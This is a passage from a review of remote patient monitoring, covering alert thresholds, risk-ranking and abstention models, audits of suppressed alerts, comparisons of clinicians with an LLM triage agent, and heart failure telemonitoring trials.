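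Personal limits don't necessarily reduce the number of alerts. When van Rossum and colleagues set limits from each patient's first 24 hours, the share of complications detected rose from 61% to 78%, but alarms nearly quadrupled to 1.81 a day. A patient's heart rate during a day in bed after surgery may be a poor guide to their heart rate once they start walking.

Personal limits can also miss readings that need attention. Kim and colleagues compared their agent, Sentinel, with two simpler methods on 467 readings. Fixed thresholds rated 250 readings urgent, but most of the clinicians thought 148 of those needed only monitoring or no response. Rolling personal baselines erred in the other direction, rating 370 readings as no problem when the clinicians' majority verdict put only 242 in that category. The baselines missed at least 128 readings that most clinicians thought deserved some attention.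 Many of these patients had been unwell for so long that the software treated their abnormal values as normal.

A baseline calculated from a patient's recent readings can miss a slow decline. Suppose Mrs Pell gains 0.2 kg a day and the software compares each morning's weight with her average over the previous seven days. The difference is always 0.8 kg, so an alert set at 2 kg never sounds, though she gains 6 kg in a month. The guideline's rule of 2 kg in three days would miss it too. Comparing her weight with a fixed reference, such as her weight on leaving hospital, would raise an alert on day ten.

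### Closing alerts automatically

Some platforms both sort alerts and close them. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) analyses a year of data from a blood-pressure programme at Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam. The programme's 174 patients sent 30,184 measurements, which triggered 17,293 alerts. The platform processed 13,647 of them (79%) automatically and left 3,646 to nurses.

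The automation was simpler than that percentage suggests, because 11,769 of the alerts it processed only recorded that a patient had missed a measurement. Of the 5,247 alerts about readings, the platform handled 1,878, or 36%. Some of these were good news, such as a patient reaching the target blood pressure, and the platform could respond with a message and a new measurement schedule.

Closing a notice about one missed measurement seems reasonable when patients measure four times a day. Several days without a measurement are more worrying. The platform has a separate alert for this, and nurses handled 277 alerts about missing measurements during the year.

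More filtering seemed possible. Nurses reviewed all of a patient's alerts from one day together, and 77% of these reviews led only to paperwork, while 7% led to a change of treatment. The researchers calculated that raising the single-reading alert threshold from 170 to 180 systolic, or from 105 to 110 diastolic, would remove about half of the alerts of each type. They considered this relatively safe because the share of alerts leading to clinical action would rise only slightly, from 29% to about 33%.

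But if the total halves and the useful share barely changes, many useful alerts disappear. In the diastolic group, 297 alerts had led a nurse to phone or message the patient, and the new thresholds would remove more than 100 of them. Some of the patients would still have triggered a separate alert for a run of high readings. The team reports no emergency admissions or major heart problems since the programme began, but the study didn't collect the clinical data needed to test the new thresholds.

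Reviewing individual patients may be safer than raising everyone's threshold. Just 25 people produced more than half of the alerts that nurses handled. The team reviewed their cases, found it could adjust the thresholds for three, and gave three others better instructions for measuring. Seven more left the programme because they lacked the digital skills or couldn't keep to the schedule. Such departures also reduce alerts, but people who struggle with the technology then lose the monitoring.

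### Ranking patients by risk

Ranking keeps every patient on the list but changes the order in which the nurse reviews them. If the nurse runs out of time before reaching the bottom, the remaining patients go unreviewed, as if the software had filtered them out.

The most detailed example uses data from TIM-HF2, a German trial of remote monitoring in heart failure. Staff at a central unit reviewed every monitored patient's readings daily, in an order set by simple rules. *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation* describes a machine-learning model meant to replace those rules. The model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned heart failure admission in the next seven days.

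The model works in two stages. The first estimates each patient's risk of dying within a year from information collected at the start of the trial. The developers considered 84 variables and kept 27. The most influential was NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain. The second stage is a small neural network that uses 14 predictors chosen from 20 candidates. Eighteen of the candidates came from the daily readings, including weight, blood pressure, oxygen, heart-rhythm measurements and how well patients said they felt. The other two were the first-stage risk estimate and whether the patient had left hospital after a heart failure admission in the past 30 days.

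The developers trained the network on 570 patients and tested it on another 195. The test patients sent data on 61,640 days, 425 of which fell in the week before an admission. If each admission accounts for seven of those days, the test included only about 60 admissions.

The model's area under the curve was 0.855, compared with 0.727 for the trial's rules. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random day before an admission than to a random uneventful day, so guessing would score 0.5. It doesn't account for how rare admissions are, but the area under the precision-recall curve does. That second measure is roughly the average positive predictive value as the alert threshold moves from strict to lenient. The model scored only 0.061 on it, the trial's rules scored 0.018, and guessing would score about 0.007. The model is much better than the rules at ranking patients for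 review, but on average only about 6% of its alerts would be real, which is below the 9% minimum for the automatic ambulance in the earlier example.

The first-stage estimate, which doesn't change from day to day, was also the most influential predictor in the final model. Much of the model's predictive power may therefore come from identifying who is generally very ill, and less from detecting when they are getting worse. The daily readings do seem to add some information, because the median score rose steadily over the three weeks before an admission.

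The developers then simulated a year in which staff reviewed only the highest-ranked patients each day. By reviewing the top tenth, staff would have seen 81.4% of admitted patients at least once in the week before admission, about 10 percentage points more than with the trial's rules. Reviewing the top third would have raised this to 95%. In the imaginary service with 500 patients and one nurse, reviewing the top tenth would mean 50 reviews a day, which would take about five and a half hours at six and a half minutes each. Reviewing the top third would take 18 hours.

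A simulation can show that a patient would have been on the nurse's list, but not that the nurse would have noticed anything wrong or had time to prevent the admission, since a patient who first appears on the list the day before admission still counts. In the trial, staff reviewed everybody and treated some patients early, so any admissions they prevented are missing from the data. Staff may also have been keeping some of the low-ranked patients well, and the simulation can't show what would happen to those patients if nobody looked at their readings. The test patients came from the same trial as the training patients, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

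The developers suggest that no patient should go beyond a set number of days without review, and that people who have just joined or recently left hospital should have priority whatever their score. A service would also need a separate check for missing data, because the model fills a gap with the patient's last reading, and someone who stops weighing herself therefore looks stable.

A fixed daily quota can also leave out patients who need review. During a flu outbreak, the patient ranked 51st may be sicker than the patient ranked tenth in an ordinary week, but the nurse will still stop at 50. Reviewing every patient above a set score would help, although the nurse's workload would then vary.

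### Letting the software answer “I don't know”

Software can also decline to decide and pass the case to a person, which is called abstention. Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, used abstention in detecting urinary tract infections (UTIs), which are easy to miss in old age. Motion and door sensors record how people move around at home. The system uses five signals from these data and health records, including nighttime bathroom trips and whether the person has had a health problem in the previous three days. Each day it answers “UTI”, “No UTI” or “I don't know”, and a nurse looks into the uncertain cases.

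The method starts with an ordinary model that gives each day a probability of infection, *p*. The researchers set aside some days with known answers for calibration. They represent an infection day by the number 0.75 and any other day by 0.25. Calling this number *c*, they calculate an error score for each calibration day:

score = (*c* − *p*)² ÷ (2 − |*p* − 0.5|).

They then find *q*, the smallest value that is at least as large as 90% of the scores. For a new day, the system sets *c* to 0.75 if *p* is at least 0.5 and to 0.25 otherwise. Its interval contains every probability that would score *q* or less against that *c*. If *q* is 0.02, a predicted infection gets an interval from about 0.55 to 0.93, which is entirely above 0.5, so the system answers “UTI”. If *q* is 0.04, the interval starts at 0.47 and therefore includes 0.5, so the system normally abstains. A second rule still allows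 an answer when the estimated probability on one side of 0.5 is at least 90%.

This is a version of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set the width of an interval. Ugwu and colleagues offer a proof that the interval contains the true label at least 90% of the time, as long as new days are statistically interchangeable with the calibration days.

The results don't fit that guarantee. The system abstained on 22% of days and was right on 72% of the rest, which is 56% of all days. Even if every abstention counts as a success, the total is only 78%. This is probably because the proof concerns the distance between *p* and the true label, whereas the system draws its interval around the predicted label, which is different when the prediction is wrong. The formula also gives the same interval to a day with a 51% chance of infection and a day with a 95% chance, so only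 the second rule can distinguish them.

Abstaining didn't improve accuracy much either. The underlying model was right on 69% of all days, and handing over a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on the rest by only three percentage points. This implies that the model would have been right on about 58% of the days it handed over. On the days when the system gave an answer, it found only 78% of infections. It answered "No UTI" for the other 22%, so no nurse would have known to check them.

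All these figures come from 117 labelled days from eight people, one of whom supplied 38. Infections were present on 56 days, nearly half the total, because the researchers selected those days and the ones just before and after. In everyday use, infections would be much rarer. If they were present on 2% of days and the system performed equally well, only about 6% of its "UTI" classifications would be correct, compared with 74% in the study. It might do somewhat better on ordinary days, which should be easier to classify than the days on either side of an infection.

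Models can also work less well for people whose data they were not trained on. *Urinary Tract Infection Detection in Digital Remote Monitoring* (Fan, Capstick and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger group of people with dementia. Its basic model had a sensitivity of 65% on later data, mostly from people already in the training data, but only 27% when validated on people who were not. The model also performed worse for women than for men.

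Software can also decline to make a prediction when a patient is unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital model that labels a case “indeterminate” when the patient or the data look unlike anything in its training.

### Auditing what nobody saw

A service can find the alerts its software wrongly suppressed only by checking what was suppressed. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Implantable cardiac monitors* for a filter that rejected 42.8% of heart recordings from 368 patients. They selected 2,000 recordings, 500 for each of four rhythm problems, and asked physicians to judge them. The physicians found 708 true arrhythmias, of which the filter had rejected 15. After adjusting for how common each type of recording was, the researchers, two of whom work for the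 manufacturer, estimated that the filter rejects 2.6% of true arrhythmias.

Twelve of the 15 patients had another recording of the same problem that passed the filter, either earlier or within three days. Losing a recording therefore matters less when the problem keeps recurring, but a single fall wouldn't offer that second chance at detection.

The simplest audit takes a random sample of suppressed alerts and gives them to a nurse. If a share *m* of them are real, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05. The required sample grows quickly as real events become rarer:

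| Share of suppressed alerts that are real | Sample needed | Nurse time at 6.5 minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 32 hours |
| 0.18% | about 1,700 | 184 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 324 hours |

The 0.18% row matches the heart failure test in the earlier example, where 14 of 7,958 unflagged days came before an admission. A service that checks 299 unflagged days and finds none that came before an admission can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%, but it could still be missing a serious fault. If it has 500 patients, about 400 go unflagged each day, so a share just under 1% could mean nearly four missed warnings a day, while the test catches only about three.

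For rare events, it is more efficient to start with every emergency admission and check whether the software flagged the patient in the week before. The service needs roughly 246 admissions to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points. At the German trial's admission rate, a service with 500 patients would collect these in about 16 months. This audit misses people who became ill without going to hospital, so it works best alongside a smaller random sample. That sample should include extra cases from groups for whom the filter may work badly, such as people with dementia or lung disease.

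Both audits require the service to keep what it filters out. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* describes a platform that stores the rejected recordings. The sample also has to come from the raw incoming data. In the Philips case, the events had gone missing before review, so checking only the alerts the software had deliberately rejected might not have found them. If the nurse checks the sample on the day the readings arrive, a patient whose alert the software wrongly suppressed can still get a phone call.

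## How well clinicians judge alerts, and what their power to override adds

A patient's care after an alert depends partly on which clinician is on duty. Clinicians reviewing the same reading and records often disagree about how urgent the alert is, and sometimes they disagree with their own earlier judgment.

### Six clinicians and 500 home readings

The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared Sentinel, their language-model agent, with three doctors and three nurse practitioners. They used 500 readings that 340 patients had sent in on one weekday in 2026. Most were blood pressures and oxygen levels, and 77 were weights. The patients lived in 25 US states and had a mean age of 70, and only 59 were 80 or older.

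Each reading went to three of the six clinicians, who graded it as an emergency (contact needed within an hour), urgent (contact within a day), "monitor" (review within two weeks) or "not an issue". Sentinel, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used the same grades. It had 21 tools for looking up information such as diagnoses, medicines, past readings, clinical notes and phone call records. It made about ten look-ups per reading, and about 14 for the readings it graded as emergencies.

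On average, two clinicians gave the same reading the same grade 59.7% of the time. All three agreed on 214 of the 500 readings and gave three different grades on 33. Each clinician also graded 20 of the readings a second time, and the new grade matched the old one 75.8% of the time on average, with a range of 55% to 95% across clinicians. One clinician graded 0.8% of readings as emergencies and another graded 16%, so whether a patient gets a call within the hour could depend on which clinician is on duty.

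Sentinel was more consistent. In a separate test, it graded 100 readings five times each and gave 83 of them the same grade every time. Its grades matched those of individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians' grades matched each other. Consistent grades can still be wrong, since software can repeat the same mistake.

Nobody knows which of the 500 readings were truly emergencies, so Kim and colleagues used the clinicians' majority verdict as the standard, which left 467 readings. Sentinel recognised 23 of the 24 emergencies, but it graded 56 readings as emergencies, so only 41.1% of those grades matched the majority. Of the 80 readings the majority judged urgent, Sentinel gave the same grade to only 45 (56.3%).

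These two low figures largely reflect the same disagreement. The published totals imply that Sentinel gave an emergency grade to 23 or 24 readings that the majority considered urgent, and to only 9 or 10 that the majority thought could wait longer than a day. It made more worrying errors on 12 readings, which it graded as able to wait although most clinicians wanted action within a day.

### What the 97.5% measures

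A majority vote favours the clinicians, because each clinician's own grade counts towards the result. Kim and colleagues therefore added a leave-one-out comparison, which judged each clinician against the other two people who had graded the reading, provided those two agreed. They then judged Sentinel against the same pairs. When the pair said "emergency", Sentinel gave the same grade in 39 of 40 comparisons (97.5%) and the remaining clinician did so in 24 (60.0%). For all readings that needed action within a day, the figures were 90.9% for Sentinel and 69.5% for the clinicians.

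The 40 comparisons come from only 24 readings. If all three clinicians graded a reading as an emergency, it produced three comparisons, all catches. If only two did, it produced one comparison, a miss for the third. The two who had graded it as an emergency got no credit, because the other two graders in each of their comparisons disagreed. The totals of 24 catches and 16 misses imply that 8 emergencies were unanimous and 16 were two-to-one votes.

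The 60% therefore measures how often clinicians agree about emergencies. The lone clinician may have been right in some of the 16 split votes, but we can't tell from this study because it didn't track what happened to the patients. Sentinel matched the two-person majority in 15 of the 16. Its frequent use of the emergency grade, for 12.6% of all readings, made a match more likely but can't fully explain the result, because one clinician used the grade even more often and none of the six scored above 80%.

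Each clinician faced only 5 to 9 emergencies in this comparison, so the individual scores are very uncertain. The lowest scorer, a nurse practitioner, caught 1 of 8. But the same person recognised 20 of the 21 readings that needed action within a day, so they must have graded at least six of the seven missed emergencies as urgent. They had noticed the problem in those cases, though a call the next day instead of within the hour could still harm a patient. Without this person, the clinicians' combined score rises to 23 of 32, or 72%.

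The clinicians also worked from prepared summaries, which included a 30-day chart, the patient's diagnoses, notes from the past year and recent calls. They had no time limit, but their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds per reading. A nurse responsible for the patient might take longer, and could make a phone call.

One case suggests that haste mattered. An 87-year-old woman had come home from hospital the day before, and her weight, previously stable at about 67 to 69 kg, had risen to 72 kg in roughly two days. Most of the clinicians graded the reading "not an issue", although they had the chart in front of them. Sentinel graded it urgent. Of the two doctors who later reviewed the case, one graded it urgent and the other an emergency.

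These two doctors reviewed all 17 readings that Sentinel had graded at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one accepted Sentinel's grade or a more serious one for 7 readings, and the other did so for 11. After discussion, they agreed to do so for 11 and chose a grade between Sentinel's and the majority's for the other 6. However, they had read Sentinel's reasoning first, and a fluent argument that a patient is in danger is hard to ignore. They also didn't review the 38 readings that Sentinel had graded lower than the majority, so the study was more likely to find the clinicians' mistakes than the software's.

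AnsibleHealth, which monitors these patients and built Sentinel, paid for the study and employs its authors, including the six clinicians. However, Anthropic and its competitors have since released stronger models, so a repeat might favour the software more. The study is reasonable evidence that software can grade home readings at least as well as a clinician who glances at a summary. It does not show whether patients would be any safer, or how a clinician with time to investigate would compare.

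### Clinicians and software together

If clinicians and software make different mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. In most controlled studies since 2024, clinicians with software have done better than clinicians without it, but no better than the software alone. None of the studies below tested alerts from older people at home, and most used written cases.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases and let half of them use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that using the model made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone scored much higher than the doctors did. A later trial by the same group tested treatment decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did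 not score higher than GPT-4 alone.

One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and set out where the two differed. They tested it with 70 doctors. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used harder cases, all of them complex kidney cases. They asked 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, for up to three possible diagnoses, with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

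In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. They preferred software-written drafts that a doctor had revised.

| Study | Measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinician alone |
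| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts* | Ratings of 4 or higher | 64.6% | 85.4% | 53.3% |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the gap between assisted doctors and the software alone was small enough to be due to chance. In the kidney trial it was about 20 percentage points.

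Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used cases closer to ordinary practice, based on questions doctors had sent to specialists about real patients. They asked 101 generalist doctors to write management plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. AI improved the doctors' plans, but these still scored below those of the best models working alone.

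The doctors who used GPT-5.4 had short conversations with it, averaging 1.8 exchanges per case, and often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the model, so the doctors had evidently thought of useful things that the model missed.

A written case gives the software an advantage because someone has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the rest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested doctors in simulated consultations instead. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without the software and 75% with it, a gain similar to those in the better trials that used written cases.

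### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

The clinicians in the kidney trial answered each case before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases, their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. They corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. The equivalent error in a monitoring service would be a nurse dismissing a correct warning, so that nobody calls the patient.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists also gave too little weight to software's output when they read chest X-rays. As a result, its help didn't make them more accurate on average, even though the software was better than 78% of them at distinguishing images with a disease from those without it.

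Wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy when people trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

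Real products should be wrong less often than that. Also, a clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software might have given it anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) makes it possible to tell how often this happens, because eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these. But in 81 of the 93 they were also wrong without AI, so the software turned only 12 correct answers into wrong ones.

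Wrong advice from the software spoiled at least 31% of the answers it could have spoiled, because at most 39 of the 120 answers can have been correct without help and 12 of those went wrong. Those 12 are still a tiny share of 5,264. In the kidney trial, only 1 of 69 initially correct answers went wrong after a mistaken suggestion, but the clinicians may hardly ever have had to resist bad advice. The 69 appear to include every answer that was right at first, and GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases too.

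Automation bias may also be weaker in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared an assessment before patients saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied from the assessment, and could barely tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had not received one.

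Explanations from the software don't reliably help clinicians judge its advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that an explanation can occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation. This is one reason to be cautious about the judgments of the doctors who saw Sentinel's reasoning when they reviewed its grades.

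Relying on software over time might also erode the skills that reviewers need. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after it came into regular use. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

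*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no clear loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate was 31.9% before they used the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped using it. Whether such software erodes doctors' skill is therefore unsettled even in colonoscopy. In remote monitoring the risk may take a different form, because a nurse who sees only the alerts software selects gets little practice at recognising an ordinary day.

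### How often clinicians override alerts, and whether they are right

Override rates in medicine are often very high. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors in different health systems override between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions. Many of these overrides are probably correct. In one medical centre, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesigned version produced 75% fewer alerts.

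*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit. An override rate can't show whether this has happened, because a doctor who considers each alert and a doctor who dismisses alerts by reflex could both override 90% of them.

Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, reviewed patients' records to find out why clinicians had not acted on some alerts. The 162 patients texted their readings from home and had a mean age of 52, younger than most people in remote monitoring. A Philadelphia clinic received 552 alerts about them. Clinicians acted on 343, after an average of 3.2 days, and changed nothing after the other 209 (37.9%).

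The clinicians had written down a reason for only 13 of the 209 decisions to change nothing. Two doctors who searched the records could infer a reason for another 106, such as a recent change of medicine or readings that were already improving. They found no reason for the remaining 90. In total, 57% of the decisions had a recorded or inferred reason. The share that clinicians actually made for a good reason could be lower, because the doctors may have inferred reasons that the clinicians didn't have in mind, and some clinicians may never have opened the alert. It could also be higher if clinicians had good reasons that they didn't record.

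Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Their mean age was 74, closer to Mrs Pell's. When a doctor opened a patient's record, an alert recommended a specific drug. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. The most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient.

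The researchers didn't judge whether each override was correct, but the doctors' comments suggest that some almost certainly were. Several patients had previously reacted badly to the recommended type of drug, in some cases with dangerous swelling or anaphylaxis. Software that started treatment by itself could have seriously harmed them. In other comments, doctors cited good readings at home or a higher blood pressure target for an elderly patient.

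The alert worked despite the many overrides. Doctors placed an order in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 34.6% in the comparison group, and blood pressure improved more in the alert group. Many doctors seem to have dismissed the alert and then prescribed the drug in their own way, so a service that counted each override as a rejection would have wrongly concluded that the alert was failing.

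Alert fatigue depends on more than the number of alerts. *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* describes nurses who reported it although each followed only one to five patients remotely, on top of an already full caseload. By contrast, *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (2026) reports that nurses in a US trial responded to more than 94% of alerts. The 529 monitored patients generated about 3,600 alerts, or roughly seven each. Nurses can evidently keep up with a modest volume, although the response rate doesn't measure how well they judged the alerts.

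### What a clinician can find out that the data lack

The reasons the two reviewers found in Philadelphia were all in the patients' records, but the rule behind the alerts used only home readings. The clinician's advantage here was access to the record, which software can now have too. For every reading, Sentinel looked up diagnoses, medicines, hospital and clinic visits and past readings, and for about half it also checked the details of previous phone calls.

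But records have gaps and mistakes. In the kidney study, one patient noticed a blood pressure drug on her list that she had never taken. Her doctor replied that they had probably ordered it because of a misunderstanding. Software that relied on the list would have treated her as taking the drug, and might have recommended a higher dose when her blood pressure stayed high. A nurse who asked her what she was taking would have quickly found the error.

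Mrs Pell's case is similar. Her record shows a prescription for a diuretic, and pharmacy data might show that she is late collecting the next supply, but neither can show that she took her last tablet on Monday. After 120 of the 552 alerts in Philadelphia, clinicians went through the patient's medicines and asked whether the patient was taking them. After 65, they checked how the patient was taking measurements. Software could also ask these questions. Kim and colleagues suggest connecting their agent to a voice system that would do so, but they haven't tested the idea.

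A nurse on the phone can also notice things she hadn't planned to ask about, such as Mrs Pell stopping for breath mid-sentence or forgetting what day it is. Software can use some of these observations if nurses record them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes CONCERN, a hospital warning system that uses the concerns nurses enter in patients' records. In a randomised trial, it reduced deaths by 35.6%. But such a system depends on nurses seeing patients, and a person at home may go weeks without seeing a nurse.

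The patient's wishes are even harder to retrieve. If the care plan in a patient's record says she doesn't want to go back into hospital, software can find that statement, but it can't tell whether she still feels the same now that she is struggling to breathe. In Philadelphia, 19 attempts to change a patient's medicine failed because the patient declined or didn't reply. Automatic prescriptions would have reached these patients too, but some of them presumably wouldn't have taken the medicine.

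### Designs meant to keep review independent

One way to limit automation bias is to have clinicians record their own grade before they see the software's. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomising doctors to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Overall scores were similar, at 85% for doctors who saw the AI first and 82% for those who judged first. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

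Having doctors judge first therefore brought no benefit in that trial. But the AI was usually right, so its influence mostly helped. The result might differ for software that makes more mistakes. The transcripts also suggested that the AI drew on the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering that answer. A service that wants two independent opinions should run the software before giving it the clinician's view.

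Clinicians who judge a case before seeing an AI suggestion may also judge it less well than they would without AI. In the kidney trial, clinicians who knew a suggestion was coming got 25.4% of cases right before they saw it, compared with 37.2% for those who had no AI. Some clinicians in the first group may have put in less effort because they expected help.

Independent grades are still useful for finding cases that need a third opinion. In the Sentinel study, the software and individual clinicians agreed 83.5% of the time on whether a reading needed action within a day. If a service sent every disagreement to a senior colleague, about one reading in six would need a second look. A small service could handle that extra work, but one already struggling to review its alerts once could not.

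Requiring a reason for each override is meant to prevent reflexive dismissal. The kidney alert required one, and prescribing improved, but the alert also included a ready-made drug order and links to guidelines, so it is unclear how much requiring reasons contributed. Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", which they did 182 times. The alert blocked the screen until they responded, and one doctor used the comment box to demand its removal. Four patients appear to have been prescribed a drug by mistake.

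The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts may be more useful than the pressure to give them. If dozens of doctors reject an alert because a patient had a bad reaction to the drug, the service can change the software to check for this first. Vague reasons such as "will review chart", which accounted for 188 overrides, don't help in the same way unless someone finds out whether the review took place.

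Limiting each nurse's caseload should reduce alert fatigue, but the evidence is indirect. *Using shared clinical decision support* cites work by Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit. The Quebec nurses' experience suggests that limiting the number of monitored patients isn't enough if nurses have a full day of other work. A small group of patients can also produce most of the alerts, as in the Rotterdam programme. A limit on alerts or reviewing time would therefore protect nurses better than a limit on patients.

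A service can also reserve its clinicians for cases the software flags as uncertain. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial with 2,164 outpatients, half of whom dealt mainly with a chatbot, with a nurse stepping in whenever the system detected uncertainty. These patients were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses, and the answers in both groups were about equally accurate and safe. But the system failed to alert a nurse to 6 of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful.

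Other software could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues had one language model review another's advice, which reduced potentially harmful errors when the final reviewer was a strong model. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models from a single company that checked their own work, probably because they made different mistakes. Fatigue doesn't affect a second model, but if it reads the same record as the first, it will also miss anything the record leaves out, such as a patient having run out of tablets.

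Services could also test their reviewers, as Kim and colleagues did, by showing them some readings twice. At the speeds in that study, regrading 20 readings takes less than ten minutes. The results would need careful interpretation, because the doctor who gave only 11 of 20 readings the same grade the second time also recognised 7 of 9 emergencies, one of the best scores in the group.

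## What trials of clinician-staffed monitoring have found

A correct judgement about an alert helps the patient only if treatment follows in time. The best evidence on whether it does comes from large randomised trials in heart failure, which measured deaths and hospital stays. Clinicians decided how to respond in all the trials described here, but the trials differed in who read the data, how quickly, and whether those readers could change treatment.

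### Tele-HF and BEAT-HF

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports on Tele-HF, a US trial of 1,653 people, with a median age of 61, who had recently been in hospital with heart failure. Half of them rang an automated line every day and answered questions about symptoms and weight on the telephone keypad. Coordinators at 33 cardiology practices reviewed the answers on weekdays and had to contact any patient whose answer raised a flag. The patient's own cardiologist could then change medicines or arrange a visit.

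Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored patients and 51.5% of the others had died or been readmitted to hospital. Deaths alone were also nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.4%. The system raised 29,163 flags, a median of 21 per patient, so the cardiologists had many opportunities to intervene.

One in seven patients never rang the line, and by the last week only 55% of the rest were ringing at least three times a week. A worrying answer given on a Saturday could wait until Monday, although the researchers told patients to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent.

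The same research group had earlier run a small single-site trial in which one skilled nurse managed the patients and readmissions fell by 44 percentage points. Tele-HF partly tested whether an automated line could achieve something similar without one-to-one calls from a clinician. The automated line did not, but small single-site trials often exaggerate benefits, so the difference between the two results is only weak evidence for the value of the nurse.

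In the BEAT-HF trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) tried to fix several of these problems. The trial enrolled 1,437 people, with a median age of 73, at six Californian hospitals. Scales and blood pressure monitors sent readings automatically to a call centre, where nurses checked them every day. The nurses also made nine scheduled coaching calls to each patient over six months.

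When a reading crossed a threshold, a nurse rang the patient to find out why. She could notify the patient's doctor, ask the patient to contact the doctor, or send the patient to an emergency department. But the call centre was not integrated with the practices that managed the patients' treatment, so someone outside the call centre had to make any change of tablets.

After six months, 50.8% of the monitored patients had been readmitted to hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others. Slightly fewer monitored patients died (14.0% against 15.8%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths in the first 30 days did differ significantly after statistical adjustment, but the researchers traced this to patients who died before leaving hospital, when home monitoring could not yet have helped them. Monitored patients who answered a survey at six months reported a somewhat better quality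 of life.

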